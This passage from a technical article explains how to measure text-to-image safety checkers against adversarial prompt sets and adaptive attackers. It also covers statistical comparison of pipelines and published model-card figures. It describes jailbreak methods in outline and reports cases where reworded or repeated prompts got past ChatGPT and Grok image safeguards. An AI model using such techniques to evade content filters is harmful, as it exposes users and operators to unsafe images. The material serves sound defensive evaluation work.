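On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 207 of the 400 PGJ prompts passed both checkers, but the judge found only 23 of the resulting images unsafe. If the other 184 were harmless, the image checker correctly passed them.

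The bypass rate is a poor guide to which generator is safer. The PGJ attack's bypass rate stayed between 49.75% and 52.25% on all seven generators, probably because the same prompt checker was applied to the same prompts. Its attack success rate varied more than threefold, from 1.75% on HunyuanDiT to 6.00% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. CogView3 had the highest bypass rate for PGJ but a lower attack success rate than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

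The margin of error on a rate of 5.75% is about 2.3 percentage points with 400 prompts, so many of the differences between generators could be due to chance. Jin and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL tend to be more vulnerable than newer models. Their results support this only weakly, since XL had the lowest bypass rate for PGJ and tied for the lowest attack success rate for DACA.

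The figures for the other three attack sets look odd because their bypass and attack success rates are identical on every generator. This means the judge rated all of the roughly 370 images that got through as harmful, compared with about one in ten for PGJ and DACA. The bypass counts for the three sets may already exclude harmless images, in which case they aren't comparable with those for PGJ and DACA.

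#### What the human check covered

The human-verified rate is never higher than the automatic one, because the formula in Jin and colleagues' supplement counts an image only if the automatic judge had already called it harmful and a panel of people agreed. Across the five attack sets and seven generators, people confirmed 93% of the judge's positive verdicts, so few were false alarms.

The formula can't reveal unsafe images that the judge missed. For PGJ and DACA together, the judge found about 290 unsafe images and passed about 2,700 as harmless. If 5% of those 2,700 were unsafe, the number of successful attacks would rise by 135, or nearly half. This is another reason to include passed images in the human check.

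A tester also has to decide whether an unsafe image counts if it isn't the one the attacker wanted. Jin and colleagues' definition of a successful attack requires an image that matches the original forbidden request, but their formula for the attack success rate omits this condition. For an operator, any unsafe image breaks the policy and should count. The share that match the original request is worth reporting separately because it shows how much control an attacker has over the result.

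#### One pairing of checkers

The paper and its supplement report results for only one pairing of prompt checker and image checker. The test therefore compares attacks and generators, but can't show whether a different checker of either kind would have stopped more.

The prompt checker also seems to have differed from the one in Jin and colleagues' single-checker test. The supplement lists a separate instruction for the attack tests, with an added rule to block text that looks designed to avoid a filter. This rule may have helped against Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts contain odd text that Jin and colleagues say a language model can easily detect, but it may also have wrongly blocked more prompts. The 13.8% false block rate measured earlier applies to the instruction without the rule, and Jin and colleagues give no rate for the instruction with it.

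The results also show why a threat model has to specify what the attacker knows about each component. MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell are "white-box" methods, which Jin and colleagues define as needing access to internal parts of the generator. Ring-A-Bell had the lowest success rate on every generator, and MMA-Diffusion always did worse than SneakyPrompt, which needs no such access. Knowing about the generator may not help much against a prompt checker that the attacker didn't know about.

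Jin and colleagues don't report how often the adversarial prompts produced unsafe images with both checkers switched off. An attack success rate of 5.75% could mean that the checkers stopped most of the unsafe images or that the prompts rarely produced any. Running the attack set with the checkers in logging mode would show which is true.

### Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of old adversarial prompts is easy to run and gives repeatable results, so it is useful for checking that an update hasn't weakened a defence. But it favours defences trained on those prompts or on others from the same attack method. In Jin and colleagues' earlier test, one text classifier caught over 95% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts but only 32% of plainly worded prompts about physical harm.

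Old prompts can also count against a defence, since a checker will do badly on prompts that researchers kept because they got past it.

The larger problem is that fixed prompts can't change in response to the defence. Real attackers can see what the service refuses and try something else. Google's paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats fixed attacks as a useful baseline but recommends also testing with attacks adapted to the defence.

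Several studies of language models have found that defences do much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and none proved robust. In a separate comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers attacks hidden in the material that an AI agent reads. Defences that seldom failed against its fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time when the attacker could see the outcome and revise the attack. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, found that attacking a language model's layered safeguards in stages can show them to be weaker than fixed tests suggest.

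Image pipelines may not have gaps of the same size, since an attacker must also get the generator to draw the forbidden content. Live services do provide some evidence, though. In June 2026, the BBC reported that a harmless-looking prompt had made ChatGPT produce graphic images, and that small changes to the prompt got past the safeguards OpenAI then added, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026).

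#### Comparing pipelines with adaptive attackers

An adaptive test has to start afresh for each pipeline. Suppose that testers spend a week developing prompts against pipeline A and another week against pipeline B, then run both sets on both pipelines. The figures are invented attack success rates:

| | On pipeline A | On pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts developed against A | 20% | 4% |
| Prompts developed against B | 5% | 15% |

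Testing with only the first set would make B look five times as safe as A, while testing with only the second would make A look three times as safe as B. The fair comparison is between the 20% and the 15%, which come from testing each pipeline on prompts developed against it.

If people carry out the attacks, the same group should work on both pipelines, with half starting on A and half on B. If everyone started on A, B would face more experienced attackers. The tester should also decide in advance how many hours the group will spend on each pipeline, because a team that stops when it loses interest will spend less time on the one that is harder to break.

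An adaptive test that finds no successful attack shows only that these attackers failed within their budget. It is still much better evidence than a good score on old prompts, provided the report states the attackers' budget and experience.

### Repeated attempts

The image depends on the random seed, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of showing an unsafe image, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

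1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the defences have a 1% chance of failing on each image, the chance of at least one failure is 3.9% over four images and 63% over a hundred. A pipeline that looks safe when each prompt gets one attempt can therefore fail often against a user who keeps trying.

Attempts are rarely independent in this way, because some prompts are much more likely to succeed than others. In the following invented cases, 1% of all first attempts succeed:

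| How the chances vary between prompts | Prompts that succeed within 1 attempt | Within 4 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 1% chance per attempt | 1% | 3.9% | 63% |
| One prompt in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 3.4% | 10% |
| One prompt in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Prompt checkers tend to produce this kind of variation because many of them give the same result every time they receive the same text. With these checkers, resubmitting a blocked prompt unchanged never succeeds. When prompts differ in this way, putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates the risk from repetition. The formula can underestimate the risk from an attacker who changes the prompt after each refusal, because later attempts may be better.

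Single-attempt rates can also hide differences between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses from the language model Llama 2 to each of 100 harmful requests, at many randomness settings. The average success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% at all but the most random settings. But as randomness increased, more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the share that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose.

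#### Measuring success by number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of requests that succeed against the number of attempts. The tester can calculate this curve from one log. If *n* images from a prompt include *c* unsafe ones that the pipeline would show, the chance that a random selection of *k* of those images contains at least one of the *c* is

1 − choose(*n* − *c*, *k*) / choose(*n*, *k*),

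where choose(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*. With 20 images, 2 of them unsafe and shown, the chance of a success within four attempts is 37%. The tester works this out for each prompt and then averages over the prompts. The method covers only repeated use of an unchanged prompt, and it can't extend the curve beyond *n* attempts. For attackers who revise their prompts, the tester has to record the attempt at which each one first succeeded.

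Results per prompt are necessary because the total number of unsafe images can't distinguish the cases in the table. Twenty unsafe images from 2,000 attempts could come from one prompt or from twenty. If they all come from one, an operator may be able to fix the problem with a single change to a checker, whereas twenty prompts suggest a more general weakness.

The tester should also submit the original harmful requests, unchanged, the same number of times, to measure how much of an attack's success comes from extra attempts alone. When Chouldechova and colleagues submitted 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, Llama 2 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The 5-point difference is uncertain because the two studies used different judges, but most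 of the other methods scored below 60%.

#### False alarms over many attempts

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of acceptable images and its errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of a hundred acceptable images. A prompt that never produced an unsafe image in a hundred attempts would then almost certainly count as a successful attack.

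The choice of judge can make a large difference to an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 answer 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times each. A check that only looked for common refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful attacks. A trained classifier counted 80% and a language-model judge 50%, while an informal review by hand gave about 42%. Some responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. In an image test, people should therefore confirm at least one unsafe image for every prompt the tester counts as a success.

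Every result should be reported with the number of attempts made, as a case from July 2026 shows. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the security firm Mindgard found that the prompt behind the ChatGPT images also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true, but nobody can tell how often the prompt works without knowing how many attempts Axios and Mindgard each made.

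## Comparing configurations and reporting the result

An operator choosing between a prompt checker, an image checker and both together has to compare all three at the same false block rate. The same rule applies when comparing single checkers, but it is easier to break with combinations, because adding a second checker raises the false block rate even if the thresholds stay the same.

### Matching the false block rate

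These figures are invented:

| Configuration | False block rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt checker alone | 2% | 80% |
| Image checker alone | 2% | 85% |
| Both, at those thresholds | about 4% | 95% |
| Both, each retuned to 1% | about 2% | 91% |

Only the last row compares the pair of checkers fairly with either checker alone. There, the pair's detection rate is 6 points higher than the image checker's and 11 points higher than the prompt checker's. The third row shows a 10-point gain over the image checker, but the pair also blocks twice as many acceptable requests in that row, and the image checker alone would detect more if it were allowed to block 4% of them.

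The two checkers don't need equal shares of the 2%. An image checker set to 1.5% and a prompt checker set to 0.5% might detect more than two checkers at 1% each. The tester can try hundreds of threshold pairs in a few minutes using the scores saved from a run in logging mode. Part of the best pair's lead will be due to luck, so the tester has to measure that pair again on new requests.

Matching at one rate answers the question only for that rate. Repeating it at several rates gives a curve for each configuration (also invented):

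| Total false block rate | Prompt checker | Image checker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 78% | 84% |
| 2% | 80% | 85% | 91% |
| 4% | 86% | 90% | 95% |

On an ROC plot of these figures, the curve for the two checkers used together lies above the other two curves throughout. The pair is therefore better at any of these false block rates, ignoring its extra delay and running cost. If two curves cross, the choice depends on how many false blocks the operator will accept.

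### Costs of misses, false blocks and delay

The plot doesn't show which point on the best curve to use. For that, the operator has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false block rate and *t* the added delay in seconds, then

cost per request = π(1 − *d*)*M* + (1 − π)*fB* + *tW*,

where *M* is the cost of a miss, *B* the cost of a false block and *W* the cost of a second's wait. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful. The table counts errors per 10,000 requests and uses one false block as the unit of cost, leaving delay aside for now:

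| Configuration | Misses | False blocks | Cost if a miss is as bad as 20 false blocks | Cost if it is as bad as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt checker, 2% | 20 | 198 | 598 | 2,198 |
| Image checker, 2% | 15 | 198 | 498 | 1,698 |
| Both, 2% in total | 9 | 198 | 378 | 1,098 |
| Both, 4% in total | 5 | 396 | 496 | 896 |

The stricter pair is better in the last column, and the more lenient pair is better in the one before it. Few operators can say exactly how much worse an unsafe image is than a wrongful refusal, but they can calculate the ratio at which the better choice changes. Moving from 2% to 4% prevents 4 misses and adds 198 false blocks, so it is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than about 50 wrongful refusals. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, that figure would be about 500. The calculation is worth repeating for each category because categories differ greatly in severity.

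The prompt checker delays every request, so a half-second check adds 5,000 seconds of waiting across 10,000 requests. If one miss counts as much as 20 false blocks, the pair at 2% saves 120 units compared with the image checker alone. The prompt checker is then worth its delay only if the operator would accept at least 42 seconds of extra waiting, spread over many users, to avoid one false block. Running the prompt checker while the generator is working would hide most of the delay, but the service would then pay to generate some images that it never shows.

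On a large service, even small error rates affect many images. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so each percentage point of false blocks would affect roughly 40 million images a week. The faster of the two new models can finish a low-quality image in six seconds. A language-model checker that takes 1.4 seconds, as Llama Guard 3 did in Jin and colleagues' test, would add nearly a quarter to that wait.

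### Testing on the same prompts

Both configurations should receive the same prompts. If only the checkers differ, they should also receive the same images, either generated with the same random seeds or, more simply, saved once and reused. If the generator differs too, the same seed may produce an unrelated picture, so only the prompts can be matched. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* similarly advises developers who switch models to record the old model's settings and results before comparing image quality, and to keep the prompt, reference pictures, dimensions and file format unchanged for the first comparison.

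Matching makes it possible to compare the configurations prompt by prompt. In this invented example, 1,000 adversarial prompts go through pipelines A and B, with one image per prompt:

| | B shows no unsafe image | B shows an unsafe image |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows no unsafe image** | 966 | 4 |
| **A shows an unsafe image** | 16 | 14 |

A fails on 30 prompts and B on 18. McNemar's test ignores the 980 prompts on which the two pipelines had the same result and looks only at the 20 on which they differed. If the pipelines were equally safe, each of those 20 would be as likely to go against A as against B, like tosses of a fair coin. With *b* the larger of the two counts, *c* the smaller and *n* = *b* + *c*, the exact two-sided *p*-value is

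*p* = 2 × [choose(*n*, 0) + choose(*n*, 1) + … + choose(*n*, *c*)] / 2ⁿ,

with a maximum of 1. For a split of 16 to 4, *p* is 2 × 6,196 / 1,048,576, or 0.012. A split this uneven would therefore be rare if the pipelines were equally safe.

The totals of 30 and 18 aren't enough to run the test. If A and B had failed together on only 2 prompts, the split would have been 28 to 16 and *p* about 0.10. If a report gives only the two rates, readers can't tell these cases apart.

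An interval is more useful than a *p*-value because it shows how large the difference might be. For *N* prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(*b* − *c*)/*N* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*.

In the example, this is 1.2 percentage points, give or take 0.9. The tester should run the same analysis on false blocks, using the benign prompts, since B may be safer only because it blocks more.

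#### Several images from one prompt

Many tests generate several images per prompt, and images from one prompt tend to resemble each other. Four pictures of the same beheading are not four independent pieces of evidence. If there are *m* images per prompt and ρ is now the correlation between the results for two images from the same prompt, the variance of the measured rate is larger than for independent images by a factor of

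1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Suppose 500 prompts produce four images each, and 2% of the 2,000 images are unsafe and shown. Treating the images as independent gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. With ρ at 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 2,000 images are equivalent to 800 independent ones and the margin is 1.0 percentage points. If all four images from a prompt always had the same result, the margin would be 1.2 percentage points.

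The tester doesn't need to estimate ρ, because a bootstrap that resamples prompts takes care of it:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Take all four images for each drawn prompt, from both pipelines, and compute the difference between the unsafe-shown rates.
3. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

The tester should treat rewordings of one request as a single group and draw or leave out the whole group. The basic form of McNemar's test needs one result per prompt, such as whether any of the four images was both unsafe and shown.

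### Images 2.5 against Images 2.0

OpenAI's Images 2.5 card is one of the few published comparisons that use a paired test. It compares two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with the Images 2.0 baseline on the same adversarial prompts.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

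The new models produced safe images significantly more often, and the safeguards blocked significantly fewer of their results. The unsafe-shown rate did not differ significantly, overall or in any category. OpenAI concludes that the new models perform "on par with or better than" the old one.

A difference can be large without being statistically significant. OpenAI gives no prompt counts, but the published percentages fit a total of about 3,100, with roughly 34 failures for Sunburst and 51 for Images 2.0. On those counts, the true difference could be anything from about zero to 1.1 percentage points, and the upper end would mean Sunburst's failure rate was two thirds lower. The non-significant result also implies that both models failed on the same prompt no more than about nine times, so pairing the results by prompt added very little statistical power. OpenAI would need around 7,000 prompts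 to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of the size it measured.

OpenAI didn't adjust its *p*-values for the number of comparisons. It made 60 (two models, three outcomes, and nine categories plus the overall result), so at the 5% level we would expect up to three to look significant by chance. Twelve were significant, so the shift from blocked to safe results is probably real, though the result for any single category could be due to chance.

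The source of protection also differs by category. For sexual content, Sunburst produced a safe image for only 10.4% of prompts, and the safeguards stopped nearly all the rest, so unsafe images were shown for 0.52%. Because the generator offers little protection there, a fault in the checkers would matter far more than in the hate category, where 87.7% of the results were safe images. The weakest category was violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, at 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare. It is the only category in which both new models scored worse than Images 2.0 (2.45%), but the percentages are consistent with 7, 8 and 6 failures out of 245 prompts, and these differences are far too small to rank the models.

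OpenAI labels the middle column "unsafe generation blocked" but defines it as prompts the safeguards blocked. Some of those prompts might have led to harmless images, so readers can't calculate an exact detection rate from the blocked share.

#### No failures in 39 prompts

Both new models scored 0.00% for extremism, against 2.56% for Images 2.0. The smallest number of prompts that fits all the extremism percentages is 39, which would make the 2.56% a single image.

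If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 39 prompts without a failure, the approximation gives an upper bound of 7.7% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 7.4%. A model that fails on one prompt in fourteen could therefore still get a perfect score. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure. These bounds apply to prompts like those in the test, not to prompts that an attacker develops against the new model.

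#### Figures from different tests

Images 2.0 scored 1.64% in this test but 0.87% in its own card in April. Its successor, Sunburst, scored 1.09%, which is better than Images 2.0 on the same prompts but would look worse if compared with the April figure. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed between April and September, and the published figures don't show which.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026. Its card describes a test with 3,077 difficult prompts, according to Arab 48's news report *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). The new Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 1.72% of the prompts and the new Flare for 2.14%. The news report mentions no false block rate.

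For both models, these figures are more than 50% higher than the September figures, most likely because the new test is harder. OpenAI also ran the 2.5 models on the new prompts and found no significant overall difference in that direct comparison. If each test had about 3,100 prompts, both increases from September would be significant in a simple unpaired calculation.

Images 2.6 can also make short animations. OpenAI says these can break the rules through movement or the order of frames even when every frame is acceptable, Arab 48 reports. OpenAI has added safeguards but admits that such violations are still hard to detect. A rate measured on still images therefore doesn't cover animations, which need their own prompts and a judge that examines the whole sequence.

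Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* reports safe rates on the T2ISafety benchmark of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. OpenAI's September results amount to a safe rate of almost 99%. The prompts, the judge and the definition of "safe" all differ, so this gap is not evidence that OpenAI's models are safer than Google's.

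### Combined scores

Some benchmarks reduce everything to one number. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, rank model-side defences on four qualities, each scaled so that higher is better:

- *S*, safety, is 1 − *h*/100, where *h* is a harmfulness score from 0 to 100 based on LlavaGuard and NudeNet.
- *P*, prompt adherence, is the CLIPScore divided by that of undefended Stable Diffusion 3.
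- *Q*, quality, is the FID rescaled between the worst and best methods in the comparison.
- *R*, robustness, depends on how much *h* rises after someone fine-tunes the defended model on harmless pictures.

The combined score is the harmonic mean,

SPQR = 4 / (1/*S* + 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/*R*),

with equal weights unless the user changes them. A harmonic mean drops sharply when any one part is low.

The fourth quality is the most original part of the benchmark. Companies often adapt a generator to a new style or a customer's products, and this can undo its safety training by accident. Alam and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 5,000 ordinary captioned photographs. These are the results for six of the eleven methods:

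| Method | *S* | *P* | *Q* | *R* | SPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.956 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.684 | 0.866 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.383 | 0.689 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.953 | 0.780 | 0.159 | 0.411 |
| EraseDiff | 0.988 | 0.593 | 0.050 | 0.726 | 0.166 |

Image quality and prompt adherence stayed the same or improved after fine-tuning, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the loss of safety. Fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi was generally more damaging, and lowered ESD's robustness to 0.291. Lighter fine-tuning, which adds small adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged, did less harm to most methods.

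There is a reasonable case for using the harmonic mean as a single score. It penalises methods that do badly on one measure, such as EraseDiff, which is very safe but ruins the pictures. EraseDiff gets 0.17, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.59. The ranking is also fairly stable. Alam and colleagues tried nine variations, including double weight for safety and triple weight for robustness, and the top three methods never changed.

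But none of the nine variations reduced the weight of robustness, which largely determines the ranking. When the score is recalculated without robustness, the five best methods all fall between 0.94 and 0.95, with ESD marginally first and STEREO among the five. An operator that never fine-tunes its generator would learn almost nothing from the full ranking. It might choose badly, because AdvUnlearn ranks far below RECE here but resisted attack prompts much better than RECE in Yousaf and colleagues' tests.

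The robustness figures also have a problem. The published formula is

*R* = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ*h*)),

where Δ*h* is the change in harmfulness. No change gives 0.5, so any higher value means that the model became safer after fine-tuning. For a method called SalUn, the table gives a safety score of 0.998, which corresponds to a harmfulness of 0.2, and a robustness of 0.726, which would require harmfulness to fall by almost 1 point. That is impossible, so the published scores can't all have come from the formula as printed. The text also gives RECE's overall score as 0.608, where the table has 0.956. The table's figure is the one that matches the four components.

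SPQR covers only changes to the generator and has no term for refusals, so an operator can't use it to choose between a prompt checker and an image checker. Alam and colleagues warn against reading the score without its four parts or optimising for it directly. The score is useful for narrowing a long list of methods. The operator should then set a minimum for each quality and compare the methods that meet every minimum. The cost formula above is also a combined score, but its weights are costs the operator chose for its own service, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and see whether the decision changes.

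### What to report

A report on a comparison should include enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

1. The policy, its date, and any categories that the tester left out or could not legally test.
2. The version and settings of every component, including thresholds, prompt rewriting and the dates on which the tester called hosted services.
3. The source of the prompts, the number in each category, and any screening, with the name of the generator used for it.
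4. The number of images and attempts per prompt, and whether the configurations shared prompts, seeds or saved images.
5. The judge's model and instruction, whether it received the prompt, and its detection and false alarm rates for each pipeline according to human labels.
6. Results for the undefended generator on the same prompts.
7. The unsafe-shown rate and detection rate by category, and the false block rate for ordinary and borderline requests separately. These should appear as counts as well as percentages, with intervals that group images by prompt.
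8. The share of acceptable requests that produced a matching image, the median delay, and the delay for the slowest requests.
9. The attackers' knowledge, feedback, time and number of submissions.
10. How many configurations the tester tried, how it chose the final one, and whether it had a stake in the result.

OpenAI's model card for its CSAM classifier has sections on how the company selected the version it launched and on performance across demographic groups. Testers can also release the log, without the pictures, so that readers can run the paired tests themselves.

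#### Questions for a published claim

Most published claims leave out several of these items. A reader can still learn a good deal by asking:

- Would a system that refused every request get a perfect score? If so, the claim needs a false block rate beside it.
- How many failures is the percentage based on? A fall from 2.56% to zero may be one picture.
- Did the older system run in the same test, or does its figure come from an earlier publication?
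- Did the competing defences have the same false block rate, or did each run at its default threshold?
- How often did the prompts produce unsafe images with the defences switched off?
- Did the developers use the judge, or a close relative of it, to tune or trigger the defence?
- If the claim rests on a combined score, does the ranking survive when the reader removes the component that matters least to their own service?
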